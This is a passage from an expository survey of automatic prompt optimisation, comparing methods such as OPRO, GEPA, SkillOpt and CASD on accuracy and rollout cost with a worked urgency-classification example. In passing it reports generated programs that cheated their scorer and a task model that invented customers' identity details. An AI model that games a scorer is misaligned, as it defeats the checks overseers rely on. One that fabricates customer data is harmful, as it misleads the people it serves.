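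In one of Li's experiments, for example, every run that used a language model to tune a predictor of income from census data ended up among conventional settings. A numerical optimiser found an unusual combination that none of those runs tried. The gain was tiny, but missing such a combination could lead to a larger loss on another task.

A search can also look more varied than it is. In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied searches for molecules, fast graphics-processor code and the best points at which to monitor a network. They looked for runs that had settled on a few design ideas and stopped improving, although much better solutions were known to exist. Of 161 runs, 78.3% showed at least some evidence of this and 55.3% showed strong evidence. The candidates often kept changing in superficial ways, such as dozens of molecules built on the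 same core. Raising the temperature, mixing several models and adding web search helped only to a limited extent and inconsistently. The study did not cover prompts, but a prompt search could easily get stuck in the same way, producing forty rewordings of "check for a deadline" and no instruction to check whether someone is in danger.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as proposers on eight tasks, including prompt searches for summarising dialogues and simplifying text, and found that the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. The successful proposers made frequent small improvements to prompts that were already good, while weaker ones drifted from idea to idea. The models' skill at directly solving the tasks explained only part of the difference. The 24-billion-weight Mistral model gave some of the best value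 for money, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a proposer, despite the LLaMA-2-70b result.

Some of this correlation is nearly true by definition, since a run that improves more often will tend to finish with a higher score. To test the link more directly, the researchers replaced some of a strong proposer's candidates with ones from a weaker refiner. Results fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, but the effect on prompts was smaller and less consistent.

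Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared proposers with one another, whereas Ran and colleagues compared each run with the best known solution. A proposer that refines prompts carefully can therefore outperform other proposers and still end its search far from the best prompt.

### Whether an elaborate search pays

The simplest search is greedy: it keeps a candidate only if it beats the current best. Its weakness is that it can get stuck on a prompt that no small change improves, even though a very different prompt would do better. Simulated annealing tries to escape by sometimes accepting a worse candidate, with probability

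exp((S_new − S_old) / T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search (it has nothing to do with the model's sampling temperature). If a candidate scores 0.02 less than the current prompt, the search accepts it 61% of the time when T is 0.04 and 14% of the time when T is 0.01.

Li found no benefit from more complicated searches. On the census task, greedy search, annealing and three parallel searches all reached practically the same result, but greedy search needed about 13 evaluations, compared with 28 for annealing and 33 for the parallel searches. On a task of writing rules to diagnose breast cancer, greedy search averaged 95.9% and annealing 94.1%, a difference of about two patients in a test set of 114. Li's explanation is that accepting worse candidates helps only if the proposer can then reach a different and better region, which it can't do if the prior keeps all its proposals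 in one region. The evidence is modest, since each method had only three runs and none of the tasks was to optimise a prompt, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing a more complicated search.

Evolutionary search also usually has only a small lead over independent sampling when both use the same number of tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five programming and mathematical tasks. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent one because its meta-prompt included earlier programs. With token use equalised and programs that cheated the scorer excluded, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it led by 23% to 28%.

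The sixfold difference in token use would mostly disappear in a prompt search, where scoring also uses a language model. Suppose an independent proposal takes 500 tokens, an evolutionary one takes 3,000, and scoring either on 100 messages takes 30,000. The totals are then 30,500 and 33,000, a difference of 8%. For prompts, it is therefore fairer to compare the methods using equal numbers of candidates. Even then, evolution led by no more than 6% in the same 12 comparisons.

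Other results favour evolution. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for managing a mobile network, with 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary searches kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few attempts. OPRO's large gain over a single batch on GSM8K also shows that feedback can matter a great deal for prompts. How much it matters seems to depend mostly on the task. The firm could therefore begin with one batch of candidates and a few greedy rounds, and run more only if the scores keep rising.

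Giving the proposer better information may help more than improving the search around it. Li also tested a stripped-down version of OPRO on the census data, in which people with low incomes outnumber the rest by about three to one. The proposer was given only past settings and their scores, and in all three runs it barely changed the setting that corrects for this imbalance. An agent that could read the detailed results of each trial consistently corrected for it, although the effect on the final score was too small to be conclusive. Examples of past mistakes may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues filled OPRO's meta-prompt with examples that earlier prompts had got wrong, the results were about the same as with random examples. They concluded that the proposer could not identify the cause of the errors from the examples alone.

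## Writing candidates from a diagnosis of errors

OPRO's meta-prompt instructs the model only to write a better prompt, even when the examples in it are past mistakes. In another family of methods, a model reads what the task model wrote on a few examples, explains in words what went wrong, and then rewrites the prompt to prevent those errors. Many recent optimisers work this way, and their prompts often improve, but it is harder to establish whether the explanation causes the improvement.

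### Textual gradients

ProTeGi (Pryzant et al., 2023) collects examples that a prompt gets wrong, has a model criticise the prompt based on those errors, and edits the prompt to address the criticism. TextGrad (Yuksekgonul et al.) extends the idea to systems that chain several model calls. It uses criticism of the final output to criticise the step before it, and continues backwards until it reaches each prompt.

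Both methods call the criticism a "textual gradient". Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, and calculates them backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the correspondence step by step. Suppose the firm's model marks "The heater I bought last week smells of gas" as not urgent.

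1. A template puts the message, the model's answer and the correct label side by side. It stands in for the loss L, the number that ordinary training reduces.
2. A model explains how the answer ŷ should change, which corresponds to ∂L/∂ŷ.
3. A model explains how the prompt p should change to produce such an answer. This corresponds to the chain rule, ∂L/∂p = (∂L/∂ŷ)(∂ŷ/∂p).
4. A model rewrites the prompt, which corresponds to p′ = p − α(∂L/∂p).

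Written criticism can't be subtracted from a prompt the way a gradient is subtracted from a model's parameters, and the step size α has no clear counterpart. More importantly, a small enough gradient-descent step is sure to reduce the error it was calculated from, whereas following written advice may not, so only an experiment can show whether the advice helps.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA keeps the criticism and drops the calculus. Agrawal and colleagues repeat the following round until the budget of rollouts runs out.

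1. The program picks a parent at random from the prompts that do best on at least one validation example.
2. The task model answers a small batch of training examples under the parent. The program records the trace, which is everything the model wrote along the way, including its reasoning and any use of tools.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each answer and, where possible, some text about why it earned that score.
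4. The proposer receives the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback. It works out which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures, and writes a revised prompt, the child.
5. The task model answers the same batch again under the child.
6. If the child's average on the batch is no higher than the parent's, the program discards it. Otherwise the child joins the pool, and the program scores it on the full validation set.

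When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. In a system with several prompts, it rewrites one per round, cycling through them.

The feedback function in step 3 is the main difference from earlier methods. Many scoring programs produce useful text but discard it. A program that tests code, for example, receives the compiler's error message before it returns a score of 0, and GEPA passes that message on. When Agrawal and colleagues had a model write code for an AMD chip, the feedback function also used the error messages to look up relevant sections of the technical manual. Where no program produces such text, people can write explanations for the training examples.

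Suppose the firm's parent prompt is "Decide whether this message is urgent. Give a one-line reason, then your answer." The program draws a batch of four messages.

| Message | Correct label | Model's reason and answer | Note from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heater I bought last week smells of gas." | Urgent | "No deadline given." Not urgent | Possible danger to people |
| "THIRD EMAIL!!! Where is my invoice???" | Not urgent | "The customer is very upset." Urgent | Invoices can wait |
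| "My flight leaves at six and I still have no ticket." | Urgent | "The flight is today." Urgent | None |
| "Do you sell gift cards?" | Not urgent | "General question." Not urgent | None |

The parent gets two of the four right. From the reasons, the proposer can tell that the model has been judging urgency by deadlines and tone, because the prompt never defines it. It might write this child:

"Mark a message urgent if someone may be in danger, or if the customer will lose something by waiting until tomorrow. Ignore tone, capital letters and punctuation. Give a one-line reason, then your answer."

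If the child gets three or four of the messages right, it goes on to the full validation set of 100. Testing it on the batch first takes only four more rollouts, so the firm can discard many poor rewrites without running them on the full set. But the test is weak. A child with the instruction "Treat every complaint as urgent" would also pass with three out of four, because it would fix the first message and leave only the second wrong. Its faults would show up only on the full set, where most complaints aren't urgent.

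GEPA's prompts can grow much longer this way. One seed prompt was a single sentence that instructed a model to write a search query from a question and a summary of a document it had already found. The final prompt, about a page long, instructed the model to look for what was still missing. If the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query was to name the region.

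### Bounded edits and whole bodies of rollouts

Rewriting a whole prompt can lose a rule that was working. SkillOpt, a 2026 method, limits this risk by making a few edits at a time to a skill document, a text file of instructions placed before the task model's input. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. After the task model runs on a batch of training examples, an optimiser model analyses the successes and failures and proposes edits that add, delete or replace passages. A setting called the textual learning rate caps the number of edits per step. The program then scores the edited document on a separate selection set and keeps the edits only if the score beats the best so far. It records rejected edits in a list to make the optimiser less likely to propose them again.

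For the firm, one step might add "Treat a smell of gas as urgent" and delete "Treat repeated emails as urgent", leaving the rest of the document unchanged. The rejected list also gives the search a record of what has already failed, which GEPA's basic loop lacks.

GEPA and SkillOpt both diagnose errors from small batches, where some faults don't show up. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) instead give a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) a file with all the rollouts from the starting prompt. They give it a single instruction, to analyse the rollouts and write a skill document. Their method, CASD, runs for only one round and does not check the document before use.

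In 24 logged runs, the agent typically wrote code to count things across all the rollouts, read the ones that looked odd, and then counted again. In one set, it found that 123 of the task model's 284 calls to a look-up tool were exact duplicates. In another, the task model had made up a customer's identity details in 16 of 50 conversations. One telecom problem could be solved only by taking a payment, which the task model had not done in any rollout. Someone reading three failed conversations could easily miss this error, because it consists only of a missing action.

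Singh and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks for tool-using agents, with GPT-5.4-mini as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5 as the proposer. Each optimiser had access to the same fixed pool of training tasks.

| Task | Starting prompt (%) | CASD (%) | SkillOpt (%) | GEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7 | 83.3 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
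| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 60.7 |

(SkillOpt ran the text game in its own set-up, where the starting score was 58.7%.) The retail scores are too close to separate with test sets of only 40 to 50 tasks. GEPA also had only 120 scored runs, while Agrawal and colleagues used thousands. When GEPA and SkillOpt received separate validation data on the last three tasks, one or the other beat CASD on each. A single analysis of many rollouts therefore looks like a strong first step, and a search with a good validation set may still improve on it.

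### Whether the diagnosis does the work

If criticism worked like a gradient, false criticism should make prompts worse. Melcer and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct answers with false ones during the search, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run had ten rounds, with three training questions per round. Most settings had 30 runs in which every new prompt replaced the old one, plus five runs with validation. In the validation runs, the proposer wrote three candidates per round, and the program kept the best one only if it scored higher than the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

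| Change to the method | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| False answers instead of correct ones | No significant fall in any of 12 comparisons |
| No answers at all | Significant fall on Web of Lies, without validation |
| One request for a new prompt instead of the gradient-like chain | Significant fall on Web of Lies, without validation |
| No examples, only a request to improve the prompt | Still better than the starting prompt on GPQA and arithmetic |
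| No examples, only a request to paraphrase the prompt | No significant gain over the starting prompt |

Most of the evidence comes from the runs without validation, which had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) of false answers. The five-run comparisons had only a 12% chance, so they can't rule out an effect of that size.

Each false answer on GPQA was the option after the correct one, so an optimiser that really descended a gradient could have learned to ask for the next option along. But in longer runs of 100 rounds, the optimised prompts did not lead the model to reproduce the false answers. When the answers were correct, training accuracy did not keep climbing either, whereas it would in a network that was memorising its training data.

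Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most of the useful edits are general, such as asking the model to reason step by step, not to give up and answer "unknown", or to stay within the length limit. A proposer can arrive at that advice from almost any failure, real or invented. False answers may even encourage it, because they make correct work look like a failure and prompt the proposer to ask for more care.

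One of the best prompts found for Web of Lies came from a wrong diagnosis. "Unknown" is sometimes the right answer to these puzzles, but the task model gives it too often. A critic model wrongly described a puzzle with an undecidable part as having a definite answer. The proposer generalised this to all such puzzles and told the task model never to accept "unknown" too early. The instruction raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct. More accurate criticism typically led to gentler instructions, which the task model often did not follow fully.

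General advice can also lower scores. Across several optimisers and benchmarks, edits that made a prompt more complex tended to go with lower scores on maths and multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. Scores on logical tasks tended to be higher with edits that asked for step-by-step work. These are associations in prompts that optimisers had already written, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

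Another way to test the diagnosis is to remove the evidence for it. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied what the proposer received and measured the average change in test accuracy over five benchmarks. They used a search modelled on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B as both task model and proposer.

| What the proposer received | How the search filtered candidates | Average gain (points) |
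|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Check on three examples, then validation | +8.0 |
| A random mix of successes and failures | Check on three examples, then validation | +3.6 |
| No examples | Check on three examples, then validation | +4.5 |
| No examples | Validation only | +1.4 |

Most of the failures-only search's lead comes from one benchmark, LiveBench-Math, where it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, it gained an average of 1.5 points, while the search with the same filters but no examples gained 2.5. Neither average is precise, because each strategy had only one search per benchmark. The experiment suggests that reading failures can help greatly on some tasks but add little on others, where rewriting the prompt without examples works about as well once the search filters the suggestions.

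*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to diagnosis. It compares feedback on wrong answers with feedback on right ones, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model. In one example, a rewrite based on a failure raised a prompt's score from 74.1% to 88.9%, while a rewrite based on a success lowered it to 38.5%. The gap was smaller in full searches of 12 steps, where GPT-4o wrote the feedback and the prompts.

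| Version of the method | GSM8K (%) | StrategyQA (%) | Object counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback on right answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback on all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback on wrong answers, no check on easy examples | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Feedback on wrong answers, with the check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback on correct answers was close to useless, though not as harmful as the single example suggests. If rewriting the prompt for any reason were enough to improve it, the row for this feedback should look more like the others. The content of the feedback given to the proposer therefore matters, at least in this set-up.

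These results are compatible with those of Melcer and colleagues. A real failure can show the proposer that the model gives up too early or miscounts, even if the label beside the failure is false, whereas a correct answer shows nothing to fix. Successes may still help alongside failures. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses failures to locate a weakness and similar successes to show what the repair should preserve. One repair raised accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, from 51.4% to 60.4%.

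Working only from failures has a cost, because the prompt collects instructions for hard cases that get in the way on easy ones. In one run by Xu and colleagues without any check, accuracy first rose to 88.9%, but after 12 steps the prompt was over 1,000 tokens long and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Their check re-tests each candidate on 20 training examples that the original prompt got right. At each step, the program accepts the best candidate for which

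improvement on hard examples > λ × loss on easy examples

where λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. Suppose a candidate fixes one of four hard messages, an improvement of 0.25. If it breaks three of the 20 easy ones, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 and the candidate can pass. If it breaks four, the right-hand side is 0.30 and the program rejects it.

### A fault that the rewrites kept

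A proposer can also keep making the wrong diagnosis. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K, starting from what they identify as GEPA's official seed prompt for this task. The prompt asks for JSON, a text format with named fields, and lists the field for the final answer before the field for the working.

The order matters because a model that writes its answer first can't use the working to reach it. The task model, Qwen3-4B, ran with its thinking mode off, so it couldn't reason before writing its output. A model that does so would probably be affected much less. Swapping the two fields by hand raised accuracy from 23.81% to 85.59%.

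GEPA never swapped the order of the fields. Each failure contained a wrong answer and faulty working, so it looked like an arithmetic mistake, and the proposer, Qwen3-8B, added tips on word problems. One revision explained that a "round trip" means doubling the distance, told the model to check its arithmetic, and included examples from the training questions. Every revision copied the faulty output format from its parent. Liu, Xia and colleagues sorted GEPA's diagnoses by type and found that none, in any of four set-ups, concerned the order of the fields.

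Their own method, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One agent proposes three possible causes, each with a label such as "task instructions unclear". A second agent writes one prompt to address each cause. The program tests all three prompts on a batch of eight questions and sends the best to validation if it improves on the parent. The search occasionally restarts from a blank prompt.

| Seed prompt | No search (%) | GEPA (%) | VISTA (%) |
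|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before working | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
| Working before answer | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
| Answer field only | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |

VISTA found the fault in its first round. But its agent chooses most of its causes from a list that people wrote in advance, and the first entry is an output format that "requires the final answer before the reasoning steps". When Liu, Xia and colleagues made the agent propose causes without the list, accuracy was 22.97%, no better than the seed. GEPA with restarts and parallel candidates added, also without the list, reached only 20.17%. VISTA's success in this experiment therefore came mainly from the list, which already included the fault. Labelling and testing hypotheses did not help when the agent failed to propose the right one.

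GEPA's fall to 13.50% is less certain than its failure to improve. On the 50 validation questions, the seed scored 26% and one of GEPA's revisions scored 38%. The gap between 38% and 13.50% is very unlikely to be luck, so the lower figure is hard to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini as the proposer, GEPA finished at 23.43%, almost exactly where it started. Both proposers were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might detect the order of the fields.

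### The case for text feedback

Agrawal and colleagues argue that text gives a proposer far more information than a score can. Four right-or-wrong marks have only 16 possible patterns, and none of them shows why an answer was right or wrong. A compiler error can identify the faulty line, and a staff note can contain a rule that the proposer would not guess, such as the firm's rule about hospitals.

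The experiments with false answers don't refute this, because Melcer and colleagues mostly gave the proposer only a question, the model's output and an answer, without error messages or expert explanations. In the tutoring project, by contrast, the experts' reasons for their labels led to a much better codebook. CASD's results also favour diagnosis. CASD writes one document and uses it unchecked, so its 20-point gain on telecom can't come from picking the luckiest of many candidates. Some of the gain might still come from general advice that the agent could have written without any rollouts, which Singh and colleagues did not test.

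Defenders can also reply that bad diagnoses do little harm if the search tests every rewrite, and there is some evidence for this. In Zhou and Cheng's experiment, adding both the check on three examples and a choice among five candidates raised the average gain of blind rewriting from 1.4 to 4.5 points. STEVE's scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points without its check on easy examples.

An edit that improves the validation score can still lower performance on new questions, though. In one search that Giummarra and colleagues ran on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20. That edit raised F1 on the selection set from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered it by 3.2 points on the test questions. Validation labels may also need more care than the training labels used for diagnosis. In an exploratory comparison, Melcer and colleagues found that false validation answers reduced accuracy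 on the arithmetic task when the training answers were already false. They had only five runs per setting, but the result makes sense because a proposer can ignore a silly criticism, while the selection program always keeps the candidate with the higher score.

The benefit of validation may also come more from choosing among several candidates than from rejecting bad prompts. In another test on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round. Validation beat accepting every rewrite when there were five candidates (p = 0.0014), but made no significant difference when there was only one (p = 0.44).

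More candidates help only if one of them contains the right idea, and on GSM8K none of GEPA's candidates did. If the firm's software expects the urgency label first and the reason second, its prompt has the same fault as the GSM8K prompt, and a hundred rewrites about gas leaks and deadlines could leave it in place. The firm could put a short list of known prompt faults in the meta-prompt, as VISTA does, and have staff explain some of the labels. It could also run a few blind rewrites through the same tests to see whether the diagnosis helps enough on this task to be worth doing.

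## Choosing among candidates, and what the search costs

A proposer can write 20 candidates in a few minutes, but finding the best one takes longer. Testing every candidate on every example uses most of the rollouts on prompts that have little chance of winning. Testing each one on only a handful of examples takes fewer rollouts but can eliminate the best prompt.

### Counting rollouts

Suppose a search tests k candidates on n examples and runs each example r times. Its cost is

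cost = (k × n × r × price of a rollout) + (proposer calls × price of a call)

With 20 candidates, 100 messages and one run per message, the firm needs 2,000 rollouts and 20 proposer calls. Running each message more than once makes a score steadier when the model's answers vary from run to run. If the firm can label more messages, though, new messages are usually a better use of the same rollouts, because they also make the score depend less on which messages the firm happened to collect.

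A full OPRO run on GSM8K is far larger. By default, it generates eight candidates at each of 200 steps and scores each candidate on about 262 questions, which takes roughly 419,000 rollouts and 1,600 proposer calls.

Most of the rollouts brought little improvement. The search found "Let's do the math!" in its first six steps, which used about 12,600 rollouts, or 3% of the total. It took another 212,000 to reach the prompt from step 107, which scored about 4 points higher on the test questions. When Zhang and colleagues ran OPRO with Gemini-Pro, it took about 21 hours, compared with four hours for "Let's think step by step."

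### Dropping weak candidates early

APE saves rollouts by testing candidates in stages. Zhou and colleagues first score every candidate on a small subset of the examples. Candidates above a threshold go on to a fresh subset, which updates their average scores, and this repeats until only a few are left. Those few are then scored on the whole set.

The firm could test all 20 candidates on 20 messages (400 rollouts) and the best five on the other 80 (another 400). That takes 800 rollouts instead of 2,000, and the five finalists still answer all 100 messages. But each message in the first stage is worth 5 points, so one unlucky answer can put a candidate that is really 4 points better than its rivals behind them.

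Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate prompt is a machine, or "arm", and each rollout is one pull. Many bandit algorithms are designed to minimise losses during learning. For example, a website testing headlines on real readers keeps returning to the one that looks best. A prompt search is different, because a rollout on a bad prompt costs about the same as one on a good prompt and only the final choice matters. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) therefore recommends algorithms for finding the best arm within a fixed budget, which use more of their rollouts to tell close contenders apart.

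Successive rejects is a simple algorithm of this kind. It runs in phases and drops the lowest-scoring candidate at the end of each one. With k candidates and a budget of B rollouts, every survivor of phase j has answered this many examples, rounded up:

(B − k) / (L × (k + 1 − j)), where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

For 20 candidates and 600 rollouts, L is about 3.1. The algorithm drops the first candidate after every candidate has been tested on 10 messages, and chooses between the last two after each has been tested on 94. The last two get nearly as much testing as in a full evaluation, but the whole procedure uses less than a third of the rollouts.

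A search that runs in rounds must also decide which prompts to build on. Greedy search builds only on the best one, while beam search keeps the best few. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) introduced ProTeGi, a beam search that rewrites each prompt in several ways, then uses a bandit algorithm to choose which of the new prompts to keep. If it keeps four prompts and rewrites each in five ways, one round produces 20 candidates.

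### Predicting which combinations will do well

These methods get information about candidates only by testing them. When candidates share parts, testing one also gives some information about the others. MIPRO, introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), uses this to choose both an instruction and a set of demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt.

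The number of combinations grows quickly. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs, the later version, MIPROv2, wrote 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt in a system. That gives 324 combinations for one prompt and 104,976 for a system with two. Testing just the 324 combinations for one prompt on 300 validation examples would take 97,200 rollouts.

MIPRO tests a small share of the combinations and fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and estimates which untested combinations will score well. In simplified form, its method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, splits the tested combinations into high scorers and the rest, then favours options that are relatively more common among the high scorers. Suppose instruction A appears in four of the five best combinations and in two of the other ten. Its share is 0.8 among the best and 0.2 among the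 rest, a ratio of 4. If instruction B appears in one of the best five and eight of the other ten, its ratio is 0.25. The next trial will probably use A, perhaps with demonstrations that the search hasn't yet paired with it.

This makes the search practical. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six optimisers on chess puzzles, and MIPROv2's most thorough setting took about 27 trials. But the surrogate identifies each instruction only by a label, not by its wording, so it has no basis for predicting the score of an untested instruction.

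### GEPA's Pareto rule

GEPA picks a parent for each revision by comparing prompts example by example. Always picking the prompt with the highest average would pass over one that has a lower average but has solved a problem the top prompt hasn't. Suppose the firm has three prompts and four validation messages, and a correct answer scores 1.

| Prompt | Smell of gas | Angry invoice query | Flight at six | Gift cards | Average |
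|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignore tone, look for deadlines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B: look for danger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C: ignore tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The rule works as follows.

1. For each message, the program lists the prompts with the best score. These are B for the gas message, A and C for the invoice, A for the flight, and all three for the gift cards.
2. It removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every message and better on at least one. A dominates C, so C goes.
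3. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with chances proportional to the number of messages on which each is best. A is best or joint best on three messages and B on two, so A has a 60% chance and B a 40% chance.

The remaining prompts form the Pareto front, which gives the rule its name. B and C have the same average, but only B stays, because it is the only prompt that catches the gas leak. Greedy search would build on A and ignore B. Under GEPA's rule, the proposer may revise B so that it ignores tone and looks for deadlines, and this child could get all four messages right. GEPA uses the rule only to choose parents, and still picks the final prompt by highest average.

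Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with two alternatives and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The task model was Qwen3-8B.

| How the search picks parents | HotpotQA (%) | IFBench (%) | HoVer (%) | PUPA (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, no search | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Best prompt only (greedy) | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | +6.05 |
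| Best four prompts (beam) | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | +5.11 |
| Pareto rule | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | +12.44 |

HoVer tests whether a system can find the documents needed to check a claim. In one greedy run, the search improved the prompt once, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve it again. The Pareto rule scored highest on all four benchmarks, but the size of each lead is uncertain because the test sets have only 221 to 300 examples and the comparison gives one score per setting, with no measure of how much scores would vary if the search were repeated.

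The pool also allows a variant called Merge, for systems with several prompts. If one line of revisions has improved the first prompt and another has improved the second, Merge combines the two improved prompts in one system. Over six benchmarks, it raised the average score from 65.2% to 66.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9% to 52.4% with Qwen3-8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that Merge was used at the wrong time for Qwen, because merging helps only once the search has produced several good and different lines of revisions.

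### How many rollouts searches use

The Pareto rule requires a score for every prompt in the pool on every validation example, which takes many rollouts. GEPA's first check uses three training examples, so testing a parent and its child takes six rollouts. If the child passes, scoring it on a validation set of 300 takes 300 more, as many as 50 of those checks. Most of GEPA's rollouts therefore go to validation. It reached its best prompt after between 79 and 737 rollouts on training examples, not counting those used for validation.

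GEPA's total budget ranged from 1,839 rollouts on two maths benchmarks to 7,051 on HoVer. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that they gave 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark, between 3 and 13 times as many as GEPA used. GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. Their headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its final prompt after 678. A customer couldn't have known to stop there without running the rest of the search to check for a better prompt. But a customer content to match GRPO's best validation score could have stopped early, after 243 to 1,179 rollouts depending on the benchmark.

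One way to use fewer rollouts is to validate fewer prompts. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, first build a pool of 100 prompts, checking each new one only on the three training examples that led to the revision. A batch of up to 25 new prompts takes 150 rollouts. They then run 20 prompts from the pool on the full validation set and return the best. They gave GEPA 30 full validations, so with 300 validation examples their method used 6,000 validation rollouts and GEPA used 9,000.

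| Average over five benchmarks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | 19.4 | 41.4 |
| GEPA, 30 full validations | 21.3 | 43.0 |
| Pool of 100, 20 validated at random | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Pool of 100, 20 validated by prediction | 22.8 | 45.7 |

The method in the last row uses a small neural network to predict a prompt's score from its text, and favours prompts unlike those already tested. It beat random choice in five of ten comparisons and lost the other five. Random choice is hard to beat here because it validates the initial prompt and 19 of the other 99, which gives it an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten best new prompts.

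The saving of a third comes from the budgets Zhou and Cheng chose, so it isn't evidence that GEPA needs 30 validations. When both methods had 20, their method had a shorter total running time in eight of ten cases, mostly because building the pool in parallel was faster.

Skipping full validation altogether would be riskier. *AdaGEPA* (2026) reports that improvements on the examples used for feedback do not reliably raise the best score on the full validation set.

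Simpler searches can also use fewer rollouts. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built a control method that writes each prompt from a few random solved examples, scores it on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. This is close to APE. Counting proposer calls as rollouts, as Chen does, a search of I rounds with n validation examples uses

(n + 1) × I

On HotpotQA, 20 rounds with 50 examples take 1,020 rollouts, 1,000 of them for validation. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average accuracy with 1,761 rollouts per benchmark instead of 3,936. It averaged only 700 rollouts on five of the benchmarks, but a small budget gave weak results on HoVer, so Chen reports a run of 7,068 there, which saved no rollouts. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, while the control did better elsewhere.

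Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, go further and drop the validation set. Their method, ReAPO, gives an agent tools for running the task model and inspecting its mistakes. The agent repeatedly revises a single prompt and returns the version that scored highest on the training examples. On six benchmarks, ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most tasks with two to seven times fewer rollouts. Choosing a prompt by its score on the examples used to revise it risks overfitting, but Dumitrescu and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this on the test sets.

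Both of these methods are greedy, so a good search doesn't always need a Pareto front. This is consistent with the GEPA comparison, because Chen's control writes every prompt from scratch and can't get stuck revising one parent, while ReAPO's agent can examine all the results before deciding what to change. The Pareto rule probably helps most when each new prompt is a small revision based on a few examples, as in GEPA.

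### What searches cost in dollars

Several recent studies recorded what they spent, including *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which examines how changing a prompt affects individual answers, and *optimize_anything* (2026), which describes a general tool for optimising prompts, code and other text.

| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | One model on one benchmark, with three optimiser calls | $0.21 to $4.80 |
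| Lesort and colleagues | 141 chess searches and 24 baseline tests | About $800 |
| Chen | Average per benchmark, including the final test | $7.70 (control), $11.34 (GEPA) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GEPA on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini | $86 |
| *optimize_anything* | Competition maths (AIME) | $6.44 |
| *optimize_anything* | An agent solving abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | $144.70 |

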